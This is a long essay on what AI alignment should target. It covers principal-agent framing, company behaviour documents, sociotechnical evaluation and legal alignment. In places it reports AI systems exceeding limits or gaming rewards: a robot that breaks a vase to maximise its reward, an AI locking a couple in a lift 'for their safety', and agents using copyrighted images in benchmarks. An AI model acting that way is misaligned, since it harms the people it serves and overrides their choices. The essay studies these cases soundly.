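LaCroix rejects the question of whether a system is aligned with "human values". He borrows a model from economics in which a principal hands a task to an agent, who may have other aims or know things that the principal doesn't. An AI system can go wrong because its formal objective is a poor stand-in for the real one, or because people can't see and check what it is doing. It can also serve some principals at the expense of others. A system may therefore be well aligned with one person and badly aligned with another. LaCroix thinks that for sufficiently complex systems, the idea of complete alignment for everyone is incoherent.

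In the hardship fund example, the family with the baby never wrote to the assistant, so any target defined by the tenant's wishes leaves them out. LaCroix distinguishes the people who build, sell or use a system from those it affects, and he expects the worst misalignment where the two groups differ.

LaCroix also argues that there are effectively no preferences everyone shares, and that values general enough for everyone to accept, such as justice, are too vague to guide a machine. Gabriel's case for human rights suggests that this goes too far, since protection from physical violence is widely accepted and fairly definite. But such rights work better as limits than as goals. They would rule out certain ways of treating the tenant without settling who should get the grant. So LaCroix's argument is a serious problem for a maximalist but a much smaller one for a minimalist.

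LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems do more kinds of work, in more places, for more varied people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had a narrow task and few people had conflicting demands on it. His claim is structural, and he supports it with examples but does not measure how difficulty grows.

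Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to keep disagreement visible instead of averaging it away. One method LaCroix describes, jury learning, models several evaluators and keeps their judgements separate. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, imitates a structured public discussion in which people air, debate and revise their views. Other researchers represent a range of permissible viewpoints instead of a single best answer. LaCroix warns that companies have commercial reasons to prefer one consistent way of responding, so disagreement tends to disappear unless an institution commits to preserving it.

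These methods work better when a model can set out several views without choosing between them, as it can when asked about the ethics of eating meat. But the housing assistant must either mention the second benefit or not, and showing the office how its caseworkers disagree doesn't settle which it should do. Someone also has to decide which viewpoints count as permissible.

Gabriel's later work with Geoff Keeling puts more emphasis on fair procedure, so that a system might count as aligned if people accept how its objectives were chosen. LaCroix objects that a fair procedure doesn't repair a bad objective or make an opaque system easier to check, and that powerful people often influence procedures more than others do. He is right, but his objections show only that fairness is not enough. He too relies on procedures, such as public consultation and democratic oversight, to decide whose values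 should count.

### What AI companies have written down

AI companies have to choose targets for their models before this debate ends. Several have published their choices in documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reject "naive instruction-following" and don't rely on any other single target from Gabriel's list. They want Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, right to decide matters within their own life, and long-term well-being. This implicitly criticises treating preferences as the whole target, but it leaves the balance between these considerations to judgement, so two careful readers could disagree about whether Claude should suggest paying the gambling tenant's landlord directly.

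OpenAI gives instructions a larger role in its Model Spec. The model follows a chain of command in which OpenAI's firm rules come before the wishes of developers and users, but developers and users can change many of the default behaviours. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that obeyed only instructions it judged good for society would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". So if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without demanding an ethical justification. This is also a moral position, because it gives great weight to users' freedom and less to the people who might later smoke.

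The documents also differ over whose interests can matter. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which published a code of conduct for its models in September, rejects the idea of AI welfare, while Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of Anthropic's document. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts of several sections, including those on good values, honesty and concentrations of power. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models also contributed. Sixteen outsiders gave detailed comments, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a priest and a bishop. According to Mint's *Why Anthropic Is Asking Religious Leaders About AI Consciousness*, Anthropic has spent months consulting religious scholars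 and philosophers. OpenAI names no individual authors for its document. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version.

The public has had a smaller part. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and made changes where they did not. The survey is useful evidence of what people think, but OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, so it was a consultation and lacks the legitimacy that Gabriel hopes voting would provide.

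Anthropic's outside reviewers had no vote either. At a Harvard event, Zittrain said Anthropic had been open that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, one "flowing from the governed". Some critics want firmer rules for changing it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic promise at least to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to say publicly if it actively overrides either. This would restrain the company somewhat but give no one outside it a say.

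Philosophers already do some of this work, at least at Anthropic. But Neerav Kingsland, of the company's internal think tank, said at the same event that Claude does not always follow the document they write.

### If philosophers cannot agree

Philosophers have argued about ethics for more than two thousand years without agreeing on a theory, so an engineer with a deadline may reasonably doubt that they will agree on one in time.

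This is a good objection to anyone who offers the housing office the correct moral theory. It has less force against Gabriel, who assumes that disagreement will continue and asks how people can live with it. Askell and colleagues make a related point about conduct when they say that people can be decent without first deciding what "good" ultimately means, and they hope Claude can too.

Developers who leave philosophy out still have to decide whose values count. For example, engineers training a system to imitate good conduct have to decide whose conduct is good and whose data to exclude, and Gabriel points out that these are moral choices. Waiting for more intelligent models would not settle the matter either. As OpenAI argues, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is clear, but it does not determine how to weigh one value against another.

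Philosophers can help with this question but can't settle it. They can show that two of the office's principles conflict, or that an argument for paying the landlord directly would also justify controlling how every tenant spends her money. They can also criticise a consensus. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. This is a difficulty for his own approach, because principles that everyone endorses may still be wrong. Philosophers do valuable work when they argue that the majority is mistaken, but they have no right to overrule it.

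The objection still has some force. Philosophers disagree about fairness as well as goodness, as Rawls and Harsanyi did, and a company can hire the philosophers whose conclusions suit it. Both are reasons to have several philosophers who disagree with one another, and to publish their reasoning.

### If developers or legislatures should choose

Some people accept that the normative problem is real but deny that it is a job for philosophers. They think either an elected legislature or the company that builds a system should choose the system's target.

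Developers understand their systems and bear some of the consequences of getting them wrong, and dissatisfied users can switch to a competitor. But the tenant can't choose another housing office, and the other family never chose the assistant. OpenAI itself writes that no single person or institution "should define how an ideal AI should behave for everyone".

Legislatures have a better claim than philosophers because voters elect legislators and can remove them. Gabriel gives similar reasons for voting, which he says treats people as equals and lets more of them live under rules they have endorsed. But he doubts that each country's principles can be sufficient, because some governments are oppressive, decent societies disagree with one another, and one model may serve many countries. Legislatures also write general rules. A law that requires the office to give "appropriate advice" would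 not settle whether the assistant should mention the second benefit. Later legal work on alignment has to deal with such gaps.

The case for legislatures is mostly about their authority to decide, and it is largely right about that. But a council with the right to decide whether a tenant or a family gets the last hardship grant still needs to know which principles it could apply, what each would mean for the two applicants, and whether its voting rule lets whoever sets the agenda pick the winner. Philosophers and social choice theorists can explain this before the councillors vote.

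## Sociotechnical alignment and the study of institutions

If the councillors vote that the housing assistant should mention the second benefit, and the engineers get it to do so every time, tenants may still end up worse off. Some may assume from the longer answer that claiming is complicated, and give up. Others may need the phone line that the office has closed because fewer people were calling. Reading the assistant's answers wouldn't reveal either problem, because they are exactly what the council asked for.

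Under a sociotechnical definition, both are alignment failures. Value alignment broadens the target but still concerns how the AI system behaves. Sociotechnical alignment also changes the thing being aligned from a model to a model in use. If the office reopens the phone line, alignment improves, even though no engineer has changed the model.

### Coal mines and the boundary of a system

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on coal mining. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who studied British pits after new machinery arrived. Before the machines, a small group of men who had chosen one another did every job on a short stretch of coal at their own pace. The machines let miners work one long face, so managers divided the work among three shifts, each with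 its own tasks. The machinery worked, but output was lower than hoped and many miners missed work. A shift that did its part badly left problems for the next, and no group was responsible for the whole. Trist and others later studied pits where teams shared all the tasks and got better results from similar machinery.

Better conveyors alone would not have solved this. Zhang and colleagues draw two principles from the tradition: a system's social and technical parts together determine whether it succeeds, and designers have to fit those parts to each other.

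Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists simplify a problem by treating part of it as a box with defined inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. Researchers who wanted fair algorithms had often put only the data and the model's predictions in the box. Selbst and colleagues argue that this hides failures that arise outside it, and they want designers to include the people and institutions that use the predictions.

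*Science and Technology Studies*, an online teaching text, gives the example of judges who see a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending before deciding whether to detain them. Suppose the model marks 30 out of 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups and is equally accurate for both. If judges detain 27 of the 30 in one group and 18 of the 30 in the other, the court treats the groups differently, but an audit of the model's predictions would not detect this.

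Selbst and colleagues call this the Framing Trap, and they describe four others:

- the Portability Trap, reusing a system in a setting it does not fit, as if another city adopted the housing assistant without changing the rules it relies on;
- the Formalism Trap, replacing a contested idea such as fairness with a formula that captures only part of it;
- the Ripple Effect Trap, overlooking how a new system changes the organisation around it, for example when caseworkers stop reading the rules themselves;
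- the Solutionism Trap, assuming that the answer must be technology when a shorter claim form might help tenants more.

### A recommender that does what its owner wants

*Aligned with Whom* (2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of its examples, a recommendation model that a developer builds to keep people engaged on a social network is directly aligned but not socially aligned.

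Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose the network can run one of two recommenders. The first earns the company £10 million a year and does £9 million worth of harm by spreading abuse and false rumours about people who may not use the network. The second earns £8 million and does £2 million worth of harm. The company will choose the first, although society's net gain would be £6 million from the second and only £1 million from the first. An engineer who improved the first recommender's performance could easily make society worse off. If a regulator charged the company for the harm, the second recommender would become more profitable, and the company would switch to it without any change in its motives.

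Someone would have to estimate the £9 million, which is much harder than the arithmetic. Economists have methods for this, though pricing abuse also involves a value judgement. Harm to the network's own users is even harder to count, because they chose to keep scrolling. *Pluralism in AI Governance* argues that clicks and watch time mostly record impulses and are a poor guide to what people value on reflection.

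Zhang and colleagues show how a rule can produce a good result from self-interested AI agents. Two agents each want as much cake as possible, while the user wants equal shares. The user makes a rule that whoever cuts the cake chooses second. The cutter then does best by cutting it in half, even though both agents are as greedy as before. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to design rules like this. However, the rule works only if the agents cannot get around it. A capable agent that still wants all the cake has a reason to try, so researchers would still need to study its goals.

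*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together. *Pluralism in AI Governance* summarises this as an approach that requires examining the AI system, the organisation that runs it, and the wider institutions around both. On this view, checking a recommender system's code is not enough if the income of the company running it depends on keeping people awake.

### Three layers of evaluation

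*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a plan for testing. It borrows from system safety, a branch of engineering whose practitioners found that checking each component separately does not show that a complex system is safe. The paper proposes evaluating an AI system at three layers, each including more of the system's context. The table applies these layers to the housing office and lists the disciplines that mainly teach the methods.

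| Layer | A question for the housing office | Methods | Disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often is the assistant's answer correct? | Benchmarks, human annotation, deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Machine learning |
| Human interaction | Do tenants understand the answer and act on it sensibly? | Behavioural experiments, user studies, monitoring of real use | Psychology, human–computer interaction |
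| Systemic impact | Do more eligible households receive support? | Pilot studies, staged release, impact assessments, forecasts | Economics, sociology, public administration |

Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation to explain why all three layers of evaluation are necessary. A capability test can show how often a model states something false. Whether anyone believes it depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the product labels its output clearly. Whether the public then loses trust in the news depends on further factors, such as the availability of good fact-checkers. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once.

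Staged release is probably the easiest way to see what the third layer adds. Suppose the office introduces the assistant in six of the city's twelve districts, which it picks at random, and counts how many eligible households claim rent support. In the districts with the assistant, the share falls from 62 to 58 per cent. In the other six it rises from 62 to 64 per cent, perhaps because of a national advertising campaign. An economist would subtract one change from the other:

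$$(58 - 62) - (64 - 62) = -6$$

Six in every hundred eligible households appear to have missed out on support because of the assistant. This could happen even if its answers were 95 per cent accurate throughout. With only twelve districts, a six-point gap might be due to chance, so the economist would compare it with the usual variation between districts.

This figure wouldn't show why people stopped claiming. To find out, a researcher could do fieldwork, sitting with tenants while they read the answers and asking what they planned to do next. She might learn that many stop at the words "you may lose part of your support". A user study could then test a different wording, and the engineers could train the model to use it.

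Social scientists can also help at the capability layer, because a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test for harmful stereotypes that used pairs of associated words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". A model could get a worse score for an association that harms nobody. Researchers who design psychological tests learn to check for such errors, which they call failures of validity.

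Weidinger and colleagues also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues think this partly reflects what companies publish when they announce a model. The count is three years old, so the balance may have changed. Researchers still use these three layers, for instance in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

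### Thick and socioaffective alignment

Two related proposals specify more precisely what researchers should study around a model. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented "thick alignment" in a lecture at Oxford in October 2023. She took the word "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who had taken it from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a thin description of a boy's wink is that his eyelid moved, while a thick description is that he was signalling to a friend behind someone's back, which an observer can report only after learning what winks mean in that place.

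According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, thin alignment is the technical work of encoding values in a system, which Nelson considers important but too narrow. Thick alignment adds close description of how people use a system, who has power over it, what incentives they have and what it means to them. It uses the methods of anthropology and sociology.

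In *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), a podcast conversation, Nelson recalls research on schools in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Well-meaning outsiders had supplied the schools with computers. Pupils said they had been given laptops and iPads because nobody cared enough to give them teachers. Someone had to ask the pupils to learn this, because counting the devices or testing whether they worked would not have revealed it.

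Nelson also discusses chatbots that young people have come to depend on, in some cases with fatal results. She thinks the companies had probably aligned these chatbots in the thin sense, because the products gave fairly reliable answers to expected questions. But people predictably turned to them for therapy and companionship. The developers could have learned of this risk from pre-release research on how lonely teenagers use a chatbot.

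In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) examine the same kind of attachment through psychology. Sociotechnical research generally examines institutions, markets and conflicts between groups. Socioaffective alignment concerns how an AI system behaves in its relationship with one user, and conflicts within that user, such as between comfort now and well-being later.

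Kirk and colleagues' main argument is that an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to align with, which developers usually assume are stable and independent of the system. For example, a user who talks to an AI companion every evening may gradually want more of its company and less of her friends'. The system can do what she wants each evening while changing what she wants over the year. Asking whether she is satisfied would then be a poor test, because the system has influenced her answer.

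People have formed attachments to chatbots much simpler than today's. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote that his secretary had watched him program it for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Chatbots are now used on a far larger scale. Kirk and colleagues cite figures from Character.AI, a company that hosts AI companions, of 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search. They also point out that much of what researchers know about people's responses to computers comes from single-session experiments. Psychologists would have to follow users for months to detect a slow change in what they want. They would also need a comparison group, because lonely people may both seek out AI companions and withdraw from their friends.

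### A review of 281 papers

A broad definition identifies the disciplines that alignment needs, but researchers may not draw on them. The July 2026 review by Dönmez and Falenska provides some evidence. They began with 37,260 papers from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. (According to the main text, all of these had English abstracts, but the more detailed appendix gives 34,135.) They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "value", "moral" and "feedback". They then sorted these by topic with software and removed groups that were clearly about something else, such as medicine or writing code, which left 790.

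Three master's students in computational linguistics then read the titles and abstracts, first practising on two batches of 50. Their average agreement about whether a paper concerned alignment rose from 0.55 to 0.80 after they discussed the first batch, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even readers trained in the field needed some discussion to agree on what alignment research is. The students judged 497 of the 790 papers to be about alignment and 291 of those to have a social side. Dönmez and Falenska dropped ten that went beyond text, leaving 281.

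The students labelled each paper's aim and could give a paper more than one label. The most common label was "underspecified", with 69 papers, followed by "safety", with 62. They labelled only one paper "legal". Dönmez and Falenska also grouped the papers by approach, and the largest group, with 75 papers, was about training models on people's preferences. In these papers, whatever preference data was available largely determined what counted as socially desirable, and the authors seldom examined the values or norms behind people's choices.

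Dönmez and Falenska give no percentage, but they conclude that researchers rarely justified their design choices by theory. They counted as theory a named theory, a concept from social science, or a reasoned argument about the behaviour or population in question. They closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture, but from the rest they chose representative papers and ones that already looked unclear, so the sample leans towards weak cases. Of those 66, they cite 24 that rest on an established theory or measuring instrument and 34 that define their central concept loosely. So researchers who study values directly use social science fairly often, though more of them do without it.

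The stem "sociotech" appears in only four abstracts in the whole archive for those years, so Dönmez and Falenska applied the label to most of these papers themselves. It would therefore be too strong to say that the researchers they reviewed adopted a sociotechnical definition and then ignored it. None of the review's ten topic groups is about what happens to an institution that uses the model. The review shows that researchers can take up a social question and answer it with the methods they already have. Weidinger and colleagues' survey supports this, since the risks they listed were largely social but most of the tests were of models on their own.

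This is unsurprising in an archive of language technology, where most authors have technical training. A benchmark also needs little more than access to a model, whereas fieldwork can take months and requires permission from a company or public office. People who adopt a broad definition therefore still have to hire social scientists, pay for slow research and let outsiders see how a system is used. Citing a theory does not replace this work. Dönmez and Falenska themselves warn that theories of national culture describe whole populations, so developers should treat them as hypotheses when they design for an individual user. If a developer instead treated such a theory as fact about an individual, a social psychologist would probably notice the mistake sooner than an engineer who had found the theory in another engineering paper.

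### Whether the definition is too broad

The main objection to sociotechnical alignment is that it has no clear limit. Poverty, loneliness and political division affect how an AI system turns out in practice, so every social problem might seem to be an alignment problem. Sociotechnical alignment also seems to lack a test of success, since nobody can report that a system has reached "collective welfare" the way an engineer working on task reliability can report an error rate. Even Dönmez and Falenska, who support sociotechnical research, complain that "alignment" has become a catch-all term for aims as different as user engagement and social acceptability.

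The best reply to the first part is to count only harms that would have changed if people had built the AI system differently, used it differently or left it out. By this test, the fall in claims is an alignment problem because it would not have happened without the assistant, but the city's shortage of cheap housing is not, because it would exist anyway. Similarly, Trist and Bamforth could study how miners and machines worked together without taking on every problem of the coal industry.

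A broad subject can still have specific tests. The housing office could require, before the release, that the assistant not reduce the share of eligible households that claim, and then compare the districts. Weidinger and colleagues describe the general procedure, which is to choose a risk, turn it into something observable, measure it, and judge the result against a standard. Airlines already work with a broad idea of safety. An accident may come from a faulty part, a misread instrument or a badly planned roster, but investigators can still tell whether accidents are becoming rarer.

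This answers the objection for effects close to where people use a system. It is less convincing for something like political polarisation, which has many causes and may leave no unaffected group for comparison. Weidinger and colleagues admit that systemic effects are hard to assess and that some may not be known until after release. Supporters of the definition also can't simply say that a system "is aligned", only that it meets certain standards on certain outcomes. Those outcomes may conflict; for example, a higher take-up of benefits costs the city more. Choosing between them requires fair principles as well as measurements.

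Narrow definitions of alignment don't provide a clean test either, since no error rate shows whether a model has a hidden goal. A sociotechnical researcher using a staged release may be better able to report success or failure than an engineer trying to determine a model's goals.

Critics could say that all this is policy evaluation, which social scientists did long before AI, and that calling it alignment adds nothing. Some also object on grounds of priority, fearing that the work draws attention away from the danger of AI systems taking control. But developers have a practical reason to treat the work as part of their own. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers often control the features that lead to harm in use. If the fall in claims comes from one discouraging sentence, the company can change that sentence in the next version, provided someone tells its engineers in time.

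Nelson does not promise that thick alignment would prevent every harm. She compares it with the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. Years of discussion did not stop a Chinese scientist from later editing human genes, but the international community condemned the experiment almost at once. This standard of success is modest, and it requires people to have agreed beforehand on what would be wrong. The housing office has an advantage because legislators have already decided who is entitled to rent support, and researchers can count the entitled tenants who never receive it.

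## Legal alignment and incomplete contracts

Researchers can judge the housing assistant against the law on rent support, and the assistant could also follow that law itself. Law matters under a narrow definition of alignment because it helps a system work out what its operator wants but hasn't said. Under a broad definition, it can limit what the system does even when the operator wants something else.

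Suppose a tenant asks the assistant to help with her claim. The assistant can assume without being told that she wants the form to be honest, because few people who ask for such help want to commit fraud. If she tells it to leave her adult son off the form, it can no longer assume this. A narrow definition of alignment with the tenant as operator then gives the assistant no reason to refuse, but a definition that includes obeying the law gives it one.

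### Boxes and a vase

The principal–agent problem, LaCroix's model for an AI system that may not share its principal's aims, also arises between people. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car owner who wants a cheap and efficient repair and a mechanic who can earn more by recommending unnecessary work. The owner could offer a fixed price for getting the car through its inspection, but the mechanic might then fit the cheapest parts that will last until that date. The owner can't foresee every such trick, and writing a clause for each takes time. Some clauses would be useless because no court could check whether the mechanic had kept to them. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete.

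The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. For example, a robot might earn one point for each box it carries across a room, with a vase on the shortest route. It can carry 60 boxes an hour if it goes straight through and breaks the vase, or 50 if it goes round. The owner values each delivered box at £1 and the vase at £200. Over a ten-hour day, the direct route earns the robot 600 points but is worth £400 to the owner after the loss of the vase, while the longer route earns 500 points and is worth £500.

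| Route | Boxes carried | Robot's reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 600 | 600 points | £400 |
| Round the vase | 500 | 500 points | £500 |

A robot breaks a vase because its reward function includes no penalty for doing so. The owner could add one, but the room may also contain a lamp, a cat and a child, which the new penalty would not cover.

A human worker paid £1 a box has the same incentive under her contract, yet almost any worker would walk round the vase because she knows that people don't want their belongings smashed. If she broke it anyway, a court would probably make her pay for it, because courts read unwritten terms into contracts, such as a duty to take reasonable care. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that human contracts work despite their gaps because culture and law supply the missing terms. They wanted researchers to build AI that can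 fill gaps from the same sources. Lawyers know a good deal about how courts fill these gaps, and psychologists and anthropologists study how everyone else does, so this research needs all three disciplines even on a narrow definition of alignment.

### When more reward makes things worse

Contract theory predicts that strong incentives can backfire when an agent has several tasks and the contract rewards only some of them. A school that pays teachers by test results will probably get higher scores and less of whatever the tests leave out. If it can't measure the rest, it may do better to pay a flat salary. Developers similarly weaken the incentive when they limit how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point.

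Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed an extreme version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, resources are limited and the reward includes only some of the features of the world that the principal cares about. They worked out the conditions under which increasing such a reward indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low.

An invented case with two features shows how this can happen. The robot divides ten units of effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, and the owner's utility is

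$$U = \ln s + \ln c, \qquad s + c = 10$$

The logarithms make each feature matter more as it runs out. The reward counts only speed. When the robot raises its speed from 1 to 5, the owner's utility rises from 2.20 to 3.22, so the reward seems to be working. At a speed of 9, utility has fallen back to 2.20. At 9.99 it is −2.30, and it falls without limit as care approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can do better by updating the reward over time, much as the parties to a contract renegotiate it. But an update helps only if the system accepts it, which is one reason Christiano cares about the system's motives.

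### Where the comparison fails

A worker has wages and a reputation to lose, but a fine gives a robot no reason to be careful unless its developers have trained it to avoid fines. More importantly, a worker has motives before she signs an employment contract, whereas training helps to create an AI system's motives, which may not match the reward. The comparison with contracts therefore explains why it is hard to specify what one wants, but it doesn't help much with hidden goals.

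Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, including how much authority an agent has and what happens when the agent exceeds it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents are fundamentally software, and argues that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. The paper instead uses the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. An engineer can work from this specification without thinking of the AI agent as an employee.

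### Three uses of law

Kolt and colleagues, who include Gillian Hadfield, set out a broader programme in January 2026. They propose to build law into AI systems in three ways:

- **Rules as a target.** A system would follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place. An agent that writes advertisements, for example, would not make fraudulent claims.
- **Methods of interpretation.** A system would use legal reasoning to apply unclear instructions. If a developer tells it to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to identify the owners of anonymous accounts from public information, it would consider similar past cases and the purpose of the instruction.
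- **Concepts as a model for structure.** An assistant that handles someone's money would act only within a defined authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear, as the law requires of people in positions of trust.

The "human in its place" test is needed because AI systems are not legal persons, so most laws place no duties on them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a company whose founder leaves everything to AI agents. It argues that the agents' behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

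Legal interpretation and legal structures could help a system follow almost any target, including an operator's wishes, so they are useful even under a narrow definition of alignment. Making legal rules the target requires a broader definition. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve their principals. The proposal relies on the principle in agency law that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. Without this principle, a principal could profit by having someone else do the harm.

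Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a complement to other approaches. Legal rules could add detail to a document like Claude's constitution, and lawmaking methods could help developers consult the public about its principles. They also insist that legal alignment does not excuse a company from liability for what its system does.

### Whether models follow the law

In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) gave AI agents three jobs: choosing a picture for a commercial web page, for merchandise such as T-shirts, and for a presentation to investors. The agents chose from 200 photographs. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use, and half came from a commercial picture library. The researchers matched each free photograph with a restricted one of similar content and quality. An agent could tell which photographs were free only by reading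 the copyright notice in each file's metadata.

The table shows how often people and three of the 11 models chose a restricted picture, in per cent, averaged over the three jobs.

| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry and not worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without legal training | 36.3 | 2.2 | 47.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 13.3 | 25.8 |
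| Llama-4-Scout | 50.0 | 24.6 | 65.7 |

Without a reminder, Llama-4-Scout did no better than an agent choosing at random, which would pick a restricted photograph half the time. Hui and colleagues reviewed 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the metadata. In others it read the notice but assumed that the user had already obtained the rights. All the proprietary models broke the rule less often when told not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned copyright. Hui and colleagues suggest that mentioning licences may have prompted the models to check.

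The human figure of 2.2 per cent should be read cautiously because it seems to come from one violation in fewer than 50 choices. There were 176 participants, but the percentages fit groups of about 15. If people committed violations as often as Claude did, a rate this low would occur about one time in thirty. People are probably better at following the reminder, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

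A reminder helped much less in Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues' *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025). They wrote 60 harmless-looking requests in six areas of European Union law, including data protection and discrimination, and expanded them to 600. The seven models they tested acted legally between 38 and 55 per cent of the time. Giving one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the relevant legal text and telling it to comply made almost no difference.

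The two tests may differ because a copyright notice is practically an instruction to the agent, while an article on data protection has to be applied to the facts. If so, someone has to work out what statutes require in each kind of case, because developers can't make a system lawful by pasting the statutes into its instructions. The European figures are rough because they cover only an agent's first step and, in the worst category, only about 30 per cent of trials produced an action the researchers could score.

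### Whether models interpret rules consistently

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. The model had been told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, it locked them in the lift for their own safety.

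Courts have ways to limit such readings, including appeals, precedents and canons of construction, which are general rules for interpreting legal texts. He and colleagues tried two similar methods on principles for AI. They rewrote ambiguous principles to reduce disagreement, as a government agency might clarify a vague statute, and they told interpreters which canons to follow. They tested both methods on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations and measured disagreement by entropy. For a yes-or-no verdict, if a share *p* of the interpreters think that a response complies, the entropy is

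$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split gives 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.47, and unanimity gives 0. Both methods significantly reduced disagreement. Less disagreement makes training signals more consistent but not necessarily right, since a panel could agree on a wrong answer, such as that the couple should stay in the lift.

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text. One federal judge, Kevin Newsom, has consulted language models about whether "landscaping" covers particular work. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this use by giving 15 models 138 insurance disputes, with nine versions of the question for each. It then compared the models' answers with those people gave in an earlier study. Small changes, such as asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?", could lead to very different conclusions,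 and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. Most of the models were open, and the best-known was GPT-4, so newer systems may do better.

In the housing office, a lawyer can say whether ordinary meaning decides if a part-time resident "lives in the home", but a linguist or survey researcher would need to find out what ordinary speakers think the phrase means.

### The case for law as a target

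In a democracy, citizens elect lawmakers, can comment on proposed regulations, and can challenge decisions in court. Judges and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues contrast this with the documents in which AI companies set their own alignment targets, usually with little public input. Law is also more detailed than these documents, because courts have had to apply it to thousands of real disputes. When legislators change a law, they also change the alignment target, although engineers still have to update the system.

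These advantages depend on people continuing to make the law. If AI systems help draft statutes and decide cases, they will partly write the rules that are supposed to constrain them. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AI systems and leaving important legal decisions to humans.

Some laws are unjust, however. Kolt and colleagues answer that a well-aligned system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a lawful tax that harms a minority with little political power. A system that chose which laws to obey could undermine the rule of law, so they suggest international human rights as one possible standard. This is sensible, but law then can't be the whole target, because someone needs moral grounds for deciding which laws a system should refuse to follow.

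Laws also conflict across borders. A user might ask a chatbot for a joke about a ruler that is legal where the developer is based but a crime where the user lives. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the developer, user, servers and anyone affected are located. They propose that systems use location data and regularly updated databases of each country's law, and that researchers test how accurately the systems identify which law applies. This would help a system apply a rule for choosing between countries' laws, but legislators, courts or developers would still have to agree on the rule. The housing assistant has an easier task because nearly all its work falls under one city's rules.

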